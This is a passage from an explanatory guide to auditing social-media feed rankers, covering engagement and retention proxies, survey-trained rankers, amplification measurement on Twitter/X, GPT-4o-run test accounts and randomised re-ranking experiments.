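In their model, two creators compete for one user's attention. If the prediction errors for different behaviours are independent, the best weights for the user are proportional to

$$w_j \propto \frac{\text{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\text{VF}_j$ is the value-faithfulness of behaviour $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of its prediction error. Suppose shares have a value-faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 6, and likes have 2 and 1. Shares then deserve a weight of 0.5 and likes a weight of 2. Likes should count four times as much, even though a share reveals more, because the platform predicts shares so badly.

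Strategy-robustness makes no difference to the user in this model, because both creators put the same effort into manipulation and the order stays the same. It does matter to the creators, who would be better off if neither had to manipulate. The paper notes that the result for users would change if creators' efforts improved their work. It would presumably also change if those efforts made the work worse, as clickbait does.

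Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They calculated weights for six reactions, such as "like", "love" and "angry", from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's most-viewed links. Their weights delivered more value than weights based on value-faithfulness alone, and more than the weights Facebook then used. The top-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality sites.

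The weakness is their definition of value. They assumed that a "love" reaction meant the user valued the link, then estimated the value of other reactions from their correlation with "love". Milli, Belli and Hardt had used a more elaborate version of this method on Twitter, inferring value from several behaviours at once. Nobody asked the Facebook users what they valued, so the experiment shows the benefit of allowing for noise but doesn't establish the right weights. The findings on misinformation and site quality are stronger because they rest on separate ratings. An auditor with survey answers could use those in place of "love" and compare the resulting weights with the platform's.

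Negative feedback shows why both faithfulness and noise matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Their rarity makes them hard to predict, but when Facebook added a prediction of dislikes to its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%.

### Value that engagement can't register

A click on a video someone will remember for years counts the same as a click on one that merely passes the time. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models the possible consequences. In the model, a platform shows two items at each visit and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction of users and −1 to the rest, averaging 0 over all users. If 5% of users love the niche, for example,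 it is worth 19 to each of them.

If the platform shows two popular items, users choose one of them about 84% of the time. Showing a niche item to someone who loves the niche could raise the chance of a click only from 84% to nearly 100%, although that person's benefit would rise roughly tenfold. Showing it to anyone else would lower the chance of a click. When few enough people love the niche, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing it, so it never discovers who those people are.

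The paper's alternative policy shows one item of each kind until a user's choices suggest that they don't care for the niche, then switches to two popular items. With this policy, a platform that values only the current visit would lose 10.6% of its engagement. If the platform instead values each future visit at 99% of the one before, it would lose only 0.12%, while its users would gain 53.4% in utility. These figures come from a model that uses no platform data, and the utility gain is so large partly because the model gives a few people very intense tastes.

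In a survey, an auditor should ask both whether people valued an item and how much. A yes-or-no question, like a click, would miss most of what the niche fans gain. The auditor can also check how often the feed tries something new on users with short histories.

### How creators respond to the proxy

A proxy that passes every test today may fail once creators learn how to increase it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can improve quality, which takes a lot of effort, or use tricks such as sensational headlines, which take little. Both increase engagement, but tricks make the item worse for the user, who leaves if it isn't worth their time.

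Ranking by engagement can be worse for users than choosing at random. In a simple version of the model, the user's benefit is 1 plus quality minus tricks, and engagement is quality plus tricks. A plain post has neither quality nor tricks, so the user's benefit is 1 and engagement is 0. A rival post has 3 units of tricks and 2 units of quality, just enough to stop the user leaving. Its engagement is 5, so it ranks first, but the user's benefit is 0. If the platform recommended posts at random, creators would have no reason to add tricks, and the user's benefit would stay at 1.

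In this competition, quality and tricks rise together, because creators add quality to make up for their tricks. An auditor who found that the most engaging posts were also the best made could easily conclude that the proxy was working. Users' verdicts on the posts are a better test, because they reflect both the quality and the tricks.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the same pattern in tweets that 1,730 Twitter users had rated. Angrier tweets had more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the personalised feed. But they used likes to represent quality, and anger itself may attract likes, so this is weak support for the claim that quality and tricks go together.

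Even if creators don't respond to the ranking, heavy optimisation can make an incomplete proxy a worse guide to what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives an example in which a system pursues only some of the things people care about, and total utility rises at first and then falls. An auditor should therefore repeat the survey after any large change in weights. Suppose the invented app raises its weight on likes, and over six months the share of liked videos that people are glad of falls from 80% to 65%. Creators may have started begging for likes. That explanation becomes more likely if the share hasn't fallen for videos made before the change.

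### Whether retention is a better proxy

Platforms can reply that they are really after retention, which Stray regards as a probable sign that users benefit.

Some of the evidence Cunningham and colleagues collected supports them. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. YouTube also demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group. Several platforms said that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though others didn't. There was no clear public evidence of this.

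In the model of impulsive and reflective preferences, retention is also a better proxy than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something. It doesn't distinguish a user who gains 1 unit of value per visit from one who gains 10.

Habit weakens even that conclusion. If people open an app without thinking, they are acting on impulse when they arrive as well as while they use it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that moreishness doesn't capture the part of addiction in which past use changes how people later feel, both with and without the product. They also cite experiments in which people induced to give up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This is hard to explain if coming back is reliable evidence of benefit.

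People may also return because leaving would mean losing something unrelated to the feed. Suppose a user loses 2 units of welfare from the feed at each visit but gains 5 from messages from friends who use no other app. The user will keep coming back, and the harm from the feed could more than double before retention fell. Netflix users have no friends to leave behind, but different causes of higher retention there would still have different implications for welfare, as *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* points out.

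An auditor can test for both problems. To detect habit, the platform could turn off notifications for a random group of users and ask them, each time they open the app, whether they meant to. To detect lock-in, the auditor could compare how a change that lowered survey ratings affected retention among people with many contacts and people with few. If only those with few contacts left, retention among the others probably reflects their contacts more than the quality of the feed.

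Retention is also slow and expensive to measure. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise it, because experiments would have to be numerous, large and long, and ordinary usage data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users. Teams may therefore use a quicker proxy, such as whether people return the next day, and that proxy needs testing too.

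### Rankers trained on survey answers

Some platforms now train their ranking models to predict survey answers directly. Two 2026 papers and a company report give measured results.

Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them answer that they are uncertain. Because behavioural data would swamp the few answers, Li and colleagues gave the answers their own small part of the model, which then adjusts the main ranking. In seven-day tests in two settings, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. The company didn't have to give up engagement for this improvement, as watch time also rose by about 0.5% in each setting and seven-day retention by about 0.04%.

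Meta surveys Facebook Reels users about how well a video matches their interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that, according to the survey, only 48.3% of the videos Meta's older rules identified as matching a user's interests did so. A new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure.

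The Reels model predicts survey answers partly from the main system's existing predictions of likes, viewing and other behaviour. In effect, Meta is using survey answers to learn how much each behaviour should count, which is close to what an auditor would want. But a video can match viewers' interests without benefiting them. For example, someone could truthfully say that a compilation of car crashes matches their interests and still regret staying up to watch it.

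Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 responses to each. They preferred the one that asked how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, because the answers predicted next-day return better than engagement or the other questions did. In a 14-day experiment, a ranker that used this measure improved retention, engagement and content quality. But the question is flawed as evidence of value, because people can expect to return to something they regret. Users' average answers to it correlated at 0.63 with their answers on whether videos were worth their time, so the two questions overlap but aren't interchangeable.

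An auditor should also check what a company means when it reports better "satisfaction". *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) builds on Kuaishou's survey-trained model, but its "user satisfaction metrics" include no survey answers, only retention, time in the app, watch time, video views and actions such as likes and comments.

Once a platform ranks by predicted survey answers, those answers also become a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to them. The gains at Kuaishou and Facebook were measured partly with the same questions the models had learned to predict. Creators might learn to make videos that feel satisfying for the ten seconds before the question appears. An auditor can check for this by keeping one question out of training, such as whether people are glad the next day that they watched, and seeing whether its answers improve along with the others.

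## Compare what the feed amplifies with what users say they value

Testing proxies one at a time doesn't show what a feed contains once the system has combined them. To find out, an auditor can compare the feed with what the same person would have seen without the ranking, then ask that person which posts they wanted. The usual method is a *paired-feed* study, in which researchers collect a user's ranked feed and a *baseline feed* at about the same time. The baseline is often posts from followed accounts, newest first.

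### How to calculate amplification

*Amplification* is the relative difference in exposure to a kind of content between the two feeds:

$$\text{amplification} = \left(\frac{\text{share in the ranked feed}}{\text{share in the baseline feed}} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

If 10% of posts in the baseline feed are angry and 18% in the ranked feed are, the amplification is +80%. If the share falls from 10% to 5%, the amplification is −50%.

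If angry posts rise from 10% to 18% of a feed, that is an 80% increase, but so is a rise from 0.1% to 0.18%. Someone who reads 100 posts a day would see eight extra angry posts a day in the first case and about one extra every twelve days in the second. An auditor should therefore also report the change in percentage points.

The result also depends on whether amplification is calculated before or after averaging across users. Suppose one user's share of angry posts rises from 1% to 3% and another's from 19% to 21%. Their individual amplifications are +200% and about +11%, which average +105%. But their average share rises from 10% to 12%, which is +20%. Averaging the shares first is usually safer, because it gives less influence to users who started with almost none of the content and still works for those who started with none.

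### What the baseline assumes

Every baseline answers a slightly different question.

| Comparison | What a difference measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole ranked feed against the latest posts from followed accounts | The full effect of switching feeds, including posts from strangers | Following an account is a fair guide to what someone wants to see |
| Followed accounts' posts that reach the ranked feed against all their recent posts | How the system selects among followed accounts | Posts from strangers can be left out |
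| The ranked feed against the posts users say they want | The distance from stated preferences | The answers are sound, and users had enough posts to choose from |

A chronological feed favours accounts that post often and whoever posted just before the user opened the app, so it isn't neutral. The ranked feed also shapes it over time, because people follow accounts they discovered there and creators make more of what the ranking rewards. If a platform has spent years rewarding angry posts, its chronological feed may also contain many of them, and comparing the two feeds will then understate the ranking's long-term effect.

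Auditors also can't assume that a feed labelled "Following" is chronological. In late November 2025, X began using its AI model Grok to rank its Following feed, which had been chronological. Social Media Today reported that the new order depended on predicted engagement and relevance. Users can still choose the chronological version, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X, Grok Will Rank Posts*. An auditor who left the default setting on would be comparing two ranked feeds and would probably underestimate amplification. Auditors can avoid this mistake by checking that the posts run from newest to oldest. The studies of Twitter and X described below all collected their feeds before the change.

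### What Twitter users thought of their ranked feeds

Even with a good baseline, finding more angry posts in the ranked feed doesn't prove that the ranking works against users. They may want the angriest posts from the accounts they follow but have no setting to request them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility by asking users about each post.

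They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, hiding the page so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

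Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. Its political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the author's opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological one, an amplification of 19%. Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets and thought worse of their political opponents, though they also felt slightly happier. The readers' own politics could have biased how they judged the tweets' authors, but the results were similar when the language model GPT-4 labelled the tweets.

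Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's own experiments had found people spending more time on the platform with the ranked feed. If Twitter had promised to show people what they want to see, the ranking would narrowly have met that standard overall but failed it for political tweets.

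The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study took snapshots of feeds over two weeks. It measured feelings immediately after each tweet, so it can't show whether the hostility lasted.

### What happens if stated preferences set the order

The researchers used the same ratings to simulate a different feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see them. They then took the ten highest-scoring tweets from each user's pool of about twenty, breaking ties at random.

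This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The fall in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform that ranked this way could truthfully say it was giving people what they asked for and still break a promise to show them a range of views.

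The risk of showing people more of their own side may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people's own group. The small pool of tweets also matters, because Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked about half of them, which may have left few civil tweets from opponents to choose. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. This result is promising, but it comes from a simulation with twenty tweets per person.

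### Whose values X amplified

Asking about single posts shows what people want to see, but not whether the feed reflects what they care about in life. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with 19 basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition, societal security and the preservation of nature. In September and October 2024, 715 US users of X, matched to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds.

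A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a followed account's post would reach the For You feed. Posts expressing conservation values, which include tradition, conformity and security, were more likely to reach it (a coefficient of 0.133), while posts expressing concern for other people or for nature were less likely (−0.054).

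To compare these results with users' own values, the researchers used a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of values and $d$ is the difference between a value's two ranks. Suppose a user ranks five values in the order caring, nature, freedom, tradition, security. The feed amplifies freedom most, then nature, security, tradition and caring. The squared differences add up to 24, so the correlation is −0.2. Nature and tradition have the same rank in both lists, but caring, which the user ranks first, is last in the feed's order.

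The values in posts from followed accounts matched users' own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The correlation between users' values and what X amplified was −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132), and this correlation differed sharply by party.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
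| Values X amplified, in a second study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

An average of −0.150 is a weak negative correlation, and it describes how selection changed the feed, not what the finished feed contained. If caring fell from 30% of posts to 27% while security rose from 5% to 7%, X would be amplifying security over caring, but the user would still see far more posts about caring. The result does show that, on average, selection pushed feeds away from what users said they valued. Users also noticed a difference between the parties, but they underestimated the misalignment.

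Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. If Democrats reply to posts they object to, the system may learn to show them more such posts, which prompt more replies.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of participants' own engagement covers 961 interactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those interactions were replies, there were about 65 replies. The correlations for replies are also close to zero for both parties. The paper calls for a larger causal test.

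At least part of the party gap could have a simpler explanation. If X favoured posts about tradition and security equally for everyone, the feed would suit people who rank those values highly. It would therefore match Republicans' values better than Democrats', even if X had learned nothing from anyone's replies. An auditor could test this by estimating how much X amplifies each value for Democrats and Republicans separately. Similar estimates for both parties would favour the simpler explanation.

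### X's reply and how to test it

After the paper appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that X had once favoured replies but wrote that "This is no longer true". According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said the reply predictor had been the biggest reason people saw ragebait, or posts designed to provoke anger. He said X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts the month before, which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

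Bier's reply supports part of the study. An insider's statement that angry replies led X to show people more angry posts is probably better evidence for the loop than 65 replies. But the statement doesn't explain the difference between parties, and a change made in July 2026 can't affect findings about feeds from 2024.

The size of the improvement is harder to accept without data. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reported that Bier announced the change on 13 July as "a small tweak" to make posts more visible to people who follow each other. In X's August code, this bonus for mutual follows multiplies the weight on replies by four, not fifteen. The bonus does not change the weight on replies to strangers' posts, so strangers' ragebait would rank lower only where friends' posts overtook it.

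X could settle the question by publishing its definition of ragebait and ragebait's share of views among users with the change and among a random group without it. Outsiders could also test the claim, because a tenfold fall would be easy to detect. If ragebait fell from 10% of posts to 1%, a sample of 10,000 posts would contain about 100 examples instead of 1,000.

A better test would use feeds that volunteers had saved before and after July 2026 and compare people who have many mutual follows with people who have none, since the bonus can't apply to the second group. Comparing 2024 with 2026 would mix the effect of the change with everything else that had happened, including the end of an election campaign. Suppose ragebait fell from 10% to 2% for people with many mutual follows and from 10% to 8% for people with none. The bonus would then account for roughly 6 of the 8 percentage points,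 if the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. Volunteers should also rate the friends' posts that replaced the ragebait, because people argue with friends too.

### AI agents as test accounts

Real users differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference a feed is responding to. Sock puppets avoid this problem, but most follow simple scripts, such as watching every video from a fixed list. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to run 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

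The researchers wrote 14 personas, drawing each one's political outlook, age, gender, race, education and home city from census and survey data. They gave each persona 80 accounts. GPT-4o chose which other accounts to follow, then read each post in character and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every account had up to eight sessions a day, half on the For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. Together, the accounts recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts.

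| Content | Share of the Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

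Toxic posts had the largest amplification, but they were rare, so their share across all accounts rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, while the share of political posts rose by about 5.4 points. For right-leaning accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the amplification of toxic posts ran from −16.7% to +12.0%. This rules out anything near the 80.3% found for left-leaning accounts, but it doesn't prove that X left toxicity unchanged for right-leaning ones.

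X amplified right-leaning posts about equally for both groups. This fits the simpler explanation of the party gap, that X favours some content for everyone. The support is only indirect, because right-leaning posts aren't the same as posts about tradition or security.

The accounts never replied to anything, so their own replies can't have caused X to amplify toxic posts. X may have predicted that they would reply, based on how real people who like and follow similar things behave, or the cause may have been something other than replies.

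Synthetic accounts have several advantages:

- **Known politics:** The researchers set each account's outlook before it saw a single post. With real users, researchers often infer politics from behaviour that the feed has already influenced.
- **Controlled differences:** Within each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile, and three other groups of 20 each had a different age, gender or location. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, so differences between the groups reflect how X treated those details.
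- **Repeatability:** Another team can run the same personas again after a change in the ranking.

The controlled comparison found almost no consistent effect of age, gender or location across personas. But 26 of the 252 separate estimates were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce, and joint tests confirmed that the effects varied between personas. X seems to use these details differently for different kinds of user, and averaging across personas would hide those differences.

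The disadvantages are just as important. These accounts were new, had no real friends and never posted, so X knew less about them than about an ordinary user. The researchers told the agents to act at least once every five posts. The time spent on each post depended on how long GPT-4o took to answer, so any signal X took from reading time was meaningless. GPT-4o's own biases about how a conservative or a progressive behaves could also have shaped what X learned. Morosini and colleagues note that these biases should cancel out in comparisons between accounts with the same persona, but not in measurements of amplification.

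The number of accounts also makes the evidence look broader than it is. An auditor who runs 80 copies of one persona learns a lot about that persona but little about other people with the same politics. The researchers allowed for this by calculating their confidence intervals from the variation between the 14 personas. Auditors can use synthetic accounts to measure what a feed shows, but they need to ask real people what they value and whether they were glad to have seen a post.

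### What published code can add

Researchers can use code to help explain a pattern because they can change one part of it and leave the rest alone. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt Twitter's ranking model from its 2023 code and trained it on tweets about the 2024 US election. They judged credibility by the websites tweets linked to, so they measured unreliable sources rather than false claims.

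Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the combined replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility tweets and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. Li and Gao argue that other reactions can compensate for the missing replies because the ranking formula adds everything together. The two invented tweets below are scored with Twitter's 2023 weights.

| | Tweet A | Tweet B |
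|---|---|---|
| Reply | 2% × 13.5 = 0.270 | 0.5% × 13.5 = 0.068 |
| Repost | 3% × 1 = 0.030 | 15% × 1 = 0.150 |
| Like | 20% × 0.5 = 0.100 | 40% × 0.5 = 0.200 |
| Score | 0.400 | 0.418 |

Tweet B ranks first although it has a quarter of tweet A's predicted replies. Li and Gao's alternative multiplies the total by a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks when the points from replies and quotes fall below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and a fairly steep gate, A would keep about 80% of its score and B about 7%, so A would rank first.

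In their simulation, the gate cut low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by up to about 8%. Changing the weights was much less effective. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74.3% helped low-credibility tweets relative to high-credibility ones, and the weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference. A gate of the same form that used likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes pushed down high-credibility tweets instead. This suggests that the first gate's effect came from the mix of reactions and not just from high-credibility tweets being more popular.

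The study supports a weaker claim than its title suggests. Low-credibility tweets received about a third as many views each as high-credibility ones, in both the real data and the simulation. The claim is therefore only that adding up reactions gives low-credibility tweets more exposure than a gated formula would. The simulation also leaves out much of the real system. The rebuilt model used 18 features where Twitter's used several thousand, the simulated users never changed their behaviour, and Li and Gao had to choose a weight for quotes themselves.

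Their solution also treats replies as a sign of thought, but Epstein and colleagues found that replies matched users' values less well than likes or reposts did. Both findings could be true, since people might reply more to reliable sources and also reply to posts they object to. In that case, a gate that requires replies could reduce links to unreliable websites but increase ragebait. An auditor would have to measure both effects before recommending the gate.

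### Why output alone doesn't reveal the objective

Suppose angry posts make up 10% of a baseline feed and 18% of the ranked one. At least four things could have caused the rise, and they can act together.

| Possible cause | What might have happened | A check that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | A large weight on replies lifts angry posts | Get each post's score broken down by predicted action, or compare feeds before and after a dated change in weights |
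| The available content | Posts from strangers are angrier than posts from followed accounts | Repeat the calculation for followed accounts only, and ask for the list of candidate posts |
| User behaviour | This user often engages with angry posts | Compare accounts that follow the same people but react differently |
| Prediction error | The model expects more replies to angry posts than people write | Compare predicted and actual reply rates for angry and calm posts |

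The list of candidates is especially useful because it helps separate the effect of retrieval from that of ranking. If 17% of the candidate posts were already angry, ranking added only 1 of the 8 percentage points, and the auditor should look at how the system retrieves posts. If 10% were angry, retrieval didn't cause the rise.

If the model predicts that 3% of viewers will reply to angry posts and only 1% do, while its predictions for calm posts are right, better predictions would move the angry posts down the ranking without changing the weights. Outsiders can measure actual replies with volunteers' help, but they need the platform's predictions for comparison.

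Platforms are most likely to cite user behaviour as the cause, but it's rarely a complete explanation. People may well reply to posts they dislike, but the platform decided to count those replies in a post's favour. An auditor can test how much this behaviour matters by asking a random half of a group of volunteers to stop replying for a month to posts they object to. If their feeds become calmer than the other half's, the system was learning from those replies.

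Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, show how to narrow the possible explanations without access to the platform. They reanalysed the 2023 Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected, looking at accounts instead of individual tweets. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than others in the ranked feed, whichever party the reader supported. This could have meant that Twitter favoured the right.

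But the advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk had replied to it or reposted it. Musk's own account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of 376 matched participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts may therefore have ranked higher because their posts were more agitating and Musk had interacted with more of them.

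That makes a direct preference for right-leaning accounts less likely, but the ranking may still be flawed. Rewarding agitating posts would be a flaw in Twitter's objective regardless of who wrote them, and the political imbalance would be one of its effects. The analysis can't show that agitation caused the extra visibility, because accounts that post agitating content may differ in other ways. An auditor with access to the system could test this by comparing agitating and calm posts by the same authors and checking which predicted actions account for the difference in their scores.

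## Change the ranking and measure what happens

Comparing a feed with a baseline shows what the ranking adds, but not whether a different ranking would serve people better. Someone whose feed is full of angry posts might be just as angry without them. To find out, an auditor has to change the ranking for some people, chosen at random, and leave it alone for others. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every other way, so any later difference that is too large to be chance comes from the change in ranking. The same experiment also shows how the change affects engagement.

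### Designing the experiment

Suppose the invented video app lets an auditor test a ranker that orders videos by the predicted answer to "Are you glad you watched this?"

The auditor first decides what to randomise, and it is usually best to assign each user to one ranking. Assigning each visit separately would give more data, but the same person would then see both rankings, and a habit formed under one would carry over to the other. If users strongly affect one another, the auditor can assign whole towns or groups of friends, although this needs many more people for the same precision.

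How long the test needs to run depends on the promise being tested. A few weeks may be enough to learn whether people are glad the next day, but trust or loneliness could take months to change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking.

The test needs to measure engagement, retention and an outcome for each stated value, including values the change might damage. The auditor should *preregister* the test by adding these outcomes, the analysis and the rules for excluding people to the published plan. Even a preregistered plan may have to change. Stray and colleagues planned to report engagement per post viewed, but a software fault spoiled their count of views on Facebook, so they reported total engagement and disclosed the change.

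The number of users needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding:

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users in each of two equal groups, and $d$ is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 users per group, and detecting a difference of 0.03 requires about 17,400.

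Asking everyone the same question before the test can greatly reduce the number of users required. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of $r$, adjusting for the earlier ones multiplies the required number by $1-r^2$. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the 17,400 users to about 3,300. But only people who finish the test count towards that number. Stray and colleagues had hoped that up to 12,000 people would complete their final survey, and 3,739 did.

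### What long-term holdouts add

The A/B tests that platforms run before a launch usually last a week or two. A holdout keeps some users on the older system for many months, which gives everyone else time to adjust to the new one. The longer comparison can reverse the short test's result, as it did when Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking.

A holdout also measures the combined effect of many launches. Suppose the invented app releases 20 changes in a year, each of which raised watch time by 0.5% in its own test. If those gains compounded, watch time would be about 10.5% higher than in the holdout group, but it is only 4% higher. Some gains may have faded as the novelty wore off, some may have overlapped, and some may have been chance results that led the team to release changes with little or no real effect.

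The same launches can do damage that no single test would detect. If each one lowers the share of videos people are glad they watched by a quarter of a percentage point, probably none of the tests will show a significant change. By the end of the year, that share will have fallen by 5 points, and a comparison with the holdout group could reveal the drop.

An auditor should compare everyone originally assigned to each group, including people who stopped using the app. If the new feed drives its unhappiest users away, the remaining users will look more satisfied. The auditor should also ask how the platform retrains the older model. Failing to retrain it would make the new feed look better than it is, but retraining it on all users' data may carry some of the new feed's effects into the older model.

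### Re-ranking hostile posts on X

Outsiders can run their own experiments with browser extensions that reorder a feed before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this for 1,256 US users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign and reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025.

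A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence, distrust of others and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days, then took part in one of two week-long experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the second, with 529, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics.

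In the first experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the second, people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). When asked inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 4 to 5 points less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported a similar increase, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

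Each main result only just reached statistical significance, but together they are more convincing because raising and lowering exposure moved feelings in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties, though that rise has been slow. They measured feelings only one day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted.

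The study also shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on planned statistical power. Based on a pilot with 70 people, the researchers expected a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees. But the first confidence interval extends almost 2 degrees on either side of the estimate. At that width, a true effect of 2 degrees would reach significance only about half the time.

Showing people fewer hostile posts may have slightly reduced engagement. In the preprint, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, but neither this difference nor the one in time spent was statistically significant. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that these people did spend less time on X and give fewer likes. An auditor should probably assume that such a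 change slightly reduces engagement.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Researchers submitted ideas for rankers to a competition, and judges helped choose three. The organisers added two more, partly funded by Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes software for rating online comments. The sample was 9,386 US users who kept the extension for at least a week. The organisers randomly assigned them to one of five rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings.

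The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarisation and reported experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook time | Reddit time | X time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
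| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
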